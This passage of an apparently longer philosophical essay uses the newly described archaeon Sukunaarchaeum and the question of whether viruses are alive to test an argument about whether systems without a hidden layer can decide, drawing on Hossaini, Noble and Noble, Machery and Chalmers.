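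Ribosomes therefore look like the best remaining place to draw a line between viruses and living things, and a recent discovery has made them even more important. The biologist Takuro Nakayama and his team were studying marine plankton collected near Shimoda, Japan, when they found an unexpected ring of DNA with only 238,000 base pairs. It belonged to an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles bacteria but has a separate evolutionary history. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), because a genome this small could have been a fragment of a larger one, the team sequenced it with different technologies and assembled the data with several programs. They got the same ring every time. They named the organism *Candidatus* Sukunaarchaeum mirabile, after a very short Shinto deity.

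Sukunaarchaeum has 189 protein-coding genes, fewer than a tenth as many as Pandoravirus, and its genome is about a fifth as long as Mimivirus's. *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile Is a Novel Archaeon With an Unprecedentedly Small Genome* (2025) reports that most of these genes are for copying DNA, reading it and making proteins from it. The genome has almost no recognisable genes for metabolism, so the organism must depend heavily on a host. UA.News' *Scientists describe archaeon with 189 protein-coding genes* adds that about a quarter of the genome codes for unusually large membrane proteins of unknown function. Similar proteins occur in some parasitic archaea, which suggests that Sukunaarchaeum is a parasite too.

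These properties can be set side by side:

| | Has its own metabolism | Makes its own proteins | Multiplies without a host cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Rickettsia bellii* | Some | Yes | No |
| Sukunaarchaeum | Almost none | Yes, judging by its genes | Probably not |
| Mimivirus | No | No, though it has some of the genes | No |
| Phage lambda | No | No | No |

Biologists usually place the boundary of life between the third and fourth rows, where only the protein column changes clearly. If life requires self-maintenance, it is hard to see why Sukunaarchaeum should count as living. But if making proteins is enough, then the lack of metabolism was never the main reason for excluding viruses.

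Some caution is needed because nobody has yet seen the organism under a microscope or identified its host, and some of its proteins of unknown function might play a role in metabolism. The 2025 preprint described the organism as a challenge to the distinction between minimal cells and viruses, but Playtech's *Microbul care împinge viața la limită revine cu o confirmare importantă* reports that the version published in *Current Biology* is more cautious about this claim.

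### The comparison as an argument

There seems to be no standard published statement of the comparison between viruses and systems with no hidden layer. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Viruses do some of the things that living things do. They multiply, spread and evolve.
2. Viruses are not alive, because they lack the machinery that does this work in living things.
3. So doing what living things do is not enough to be alive.
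4. A system with no hidden layer does some of the things that deciders do. It responds to its situation with one action out of several.
5. It lacks the machinery that does this work in deciders, which is a hidden layer.
6. Deciding, like living, requires the right machinery.
7. So a system with no hidden layer does not decide.

The second premise is the one biologists dispute, and the public mostly rejects it. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* reports a survey in which 79 per cent of participants asked about the COVID-19 virus said it was alive, as did 80 per cent of those asked about cold viruses. The same participants classified animals correctly 97 per cent of the time and clouds and the moon 86 per cent of the time, so they weren't calling everything alive.

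However, if viruses turned out to be alive, fire could replace them as the example in the argument. Fire grows, spreads and consumes fuel, but nobody thinks it is alive, so it supports the third step just as well.

A bigger weakness is that facts about life can't establish the sixth premise. Some things are what they are because of what they do, and others because of what is inside them. Anything that opens tins is a tin opener, however it works, but a yellow metal that looks like gold isn't gold unless it has the right atoms. The virus example illustrates what it would mean for deciding to depend on what is inside a system, but gives no reason to think that it does. A statistician who follows Wald can agree that viruses aren't alive and still call the thermostat's output a decision. Block's talking machine is a better argument for the premise because it concerns thinking directly.

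The fifth premise is wrong as it stands. The pointer in the coin test accumulated evidence without a hidden layer, while the staircase light's lookup table had one and only looked up its answer. The premise becomes much more plausible if the missing machinery is whatever compares the results of different actions. But then the conclusion also applies to a deep network that has only learned which outputs go with which inputs, so the argument no longer depends on the absence of a hidden layer.

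### Viruses, bacteria and energy

The closest published argument to this one is Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), in the journal *Organisms*. Hossaini asks what it would take for a machine to become an agent, meaning something that can make independent, self-interested decisions. He starts with the difference between a virus and a bacterium. Since both carry genetic information, he attributes the difference to bacteria's ability to process energy, whereas a virus outside a cell is inert.

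Hossaini takes his account of agency from systems biology. In his account, an agent captures energy from its surroundings, uses it to maintain itself, and makes the substances it needs to reproduce. Its first task is to survive. A machine built to do a job works towards a goal that someone else gave it, even if it is very intelligent.

Hossaini's requirement resembles the reconstructed argument because it treats viruses and machines as lacking something that agents have, but it draws the line in a different place. It excludes a thermostat, a deep network and a chess program for the same reason, regardless of hidden layers. *E. coli* easily meets the requirement, even though a single threshold unit could copy how it compares the present with the past.

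His own examples also suggest that the difference between a virus and a bacterium may not matter much for predicting harm. He worries about machines that could spread and do harm without being intelligent. He mentions a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles, and says that if such a robot could produce its own replacements, it might cause widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels do. The smallpox virus has no metabolism and relies on a host's cells to reproduce, yet it caused one of the deadliest diseases in history.

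In the same issue, Noble and Noble (2025) replied with *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, which makes the use of chance central to agency. Their model is the immune system, which responds to a new invader by greatly increasing the mutation rate in part of the genes for antibodies, then keeping the antibodies that fit. They think organisms choose in a similar way, by generating possibilities partly at random and comparing them with the problem. They allow that a reflex may not involve a choice.

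On this account, a thermostat doesn't choose, since it generates no possibilities. The case of a phage is less clear, and Noble and Noble don't discuss viruses. Phages do mutate, but selection among the mutants happens over generations, not inside any one phage. The robot bird comes closer to choosing. It pecked at random and kept pecking at whatever charged its battery, and it has no hidden layer. Noble and Noble would probably exclude it because an engineer added the randomness. That objection is about where the ability came from and would apply to a machine of any complexity.

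### What would a thermostat borrow?

A virus borrows a cell's ribosomes and energy. If a thermostat is to deciding what a virus is to living, we should be able to say what the thermostat borrows.

Electricity is one candidate, but it wouldn't separate systems that decide from systems that don't, because a choice machine needs electricity too, and people need food.

Another possible counterpart to the host cell is the engineer's reasoning, on the view that the decision is really the designer's. This fits better, but the timing differs. A virus needs machinery that is running now, so a phage whose host has just lost its ribosomes will produce nothing, whereas a thermostat needs only the result of reasoning that ended long ago. On a planet without people, viruses would do nothing unless they reached cells, while a thermostat wired to a heater would keep controlling the temperature as long as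 it had power.

The closest match to a virus is probably the last row of Antikythera's banana detector, a simple part that relies on the complex hidden layers before it. It can't recognise anything without them, and it would give useless answers if attached to a network whose numbers meant something else, much as a phage can infect only certain bacteria.

However, the argument about the remora applies here too. The output layer recognises bananas only if we count the hidden layers as part of the system. The comparison with viruses therefore works fairly well for an output layer cut out of a deep network, but much less well for a thermostat, which was complete to begin with.

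### Can something decide without being alive?

Biologists who deny that the virus lambda is alive may still describe it as deciding whether to burst its host cell or lie dormant. If they are right on both points, something can decide without being alive. Something can also be alive without deciding, as a person is under general anaesthetic.

This doesn't refute the comparison, which requires only that deciding and living both depend on machinery. The machinery can be different, and neither has to require the other. A choice machine that compares two corridors could be a clear case of deciding without being alive, and the virus could still illustrate well how something can fall short.

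It does make the virus an awkward illustration, though, because the virus is one of cell biology's standard examples of a decision-maker, and the comparison presents it as something that falls short. Two threshold units that switch each other off, with no hidden layer, were enough to imitate lambda's switch. Anyone who accepts the biologists' usage should therefore conclude that such a network can decide, which is the opposite of what the comparison is meant to show. Avoiding this conclusion requires saying that biologists use "decision" loosely, but then the argument depends on what deciding strictly requires, and the virus adds nothing to it.

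Hossaini thinks that only living things have so far shown free agency. If the virus lambda isn't alive, he would have to treat its "decision" as a figure of speech or credit it to the infected cell.

### What kind of dispute is this?

People may disagree about whether viruses are alive, or whether thermostats decide, because they lack a theory of what life or deciding is. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that attempts to define life have this problem. Before chemists knew about molecules, they could list the familiar properties of water, but they couldn't work out from these what water was. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water", and chemists needed a theory of matter to see how different the two liquids are. All known life on Earth has a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example from which to build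 a theory of life. Sukunaarchaeum is unusual, but it shares that ancestor and so doesn't provide a second example.

A theory of agency could similarly change how people classify decisions. If someone proved that any reasonably small system that acts well in many situations must compare predicted results, that would be a reason to treat comparison as the core of deciding. But water had a structure that nobody had discovered, while we already know everything that happens in a thermostat, so a theory might show which of its features matter but won't reveal new ones.

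The dispute could also be about convention, as Koonin and Starokadomskyy believe it is for life. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that trying to define life is either hopeless or pointless. Defining the everyday concept will probably fail, because everyday concepts seldom have strict definitions. If the aim is a scientific definition, different sciences have good reasons to use different concepts and need not agree. This point about scientific concepts fits "decision" well, because Wald and the neuroscientists needed the word for different purposes and neither side has made a mistake that the other could correct.

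A third possibility is that living and deciding are matters of degree. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* proposes measuring life by how much information a system carries from its own past into its future independently of its environment. Viruses, bacteria, animals, ecosystems and even planets would then get different scores. The paper excludes things that owe their useful features entirely to outside forces or design, such as rolling stones and skyscrapers, which would presumably exclude thermostats too. A scale handles the decline from bacterium to mitochondrion better than a dividing line does. But someone still has to choose what to measure, and Koonin and Starokadomskyy's scale of selfishness would put the same things in a different order.

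In a 2011 paper on verbal disputes, David Chalmers suggested a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was verbal.

If Forterre and his critics gave up the word "alive", much of their argument would disappear, because they agree that a virion is inert and that an infected cell has a working metabolism. But they would still disagree about where viral genes come from. In 2009 Moreira and López-García argued that genes have passed mostly from cells to viruses. Forterre holds that most viral genes arose in viruses and that far more genes have moved from viruses to cells than from cells to viruses. Biologists can investigate this factual question by comparing genomes.

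If people who disagree about whether the thermostat decides stopped using the word "decide", they would have much less to disagree about, because they already agree on how it works. In the case of the rats and the lever, it would still be unknown whether a rat compares its possible actions before it presses.

A dispute about what a word means can still have practical consequences when a rule contains that word. In the SCHUFA case, the woman's right to an explanation depended on whether the judges called the score a decision.
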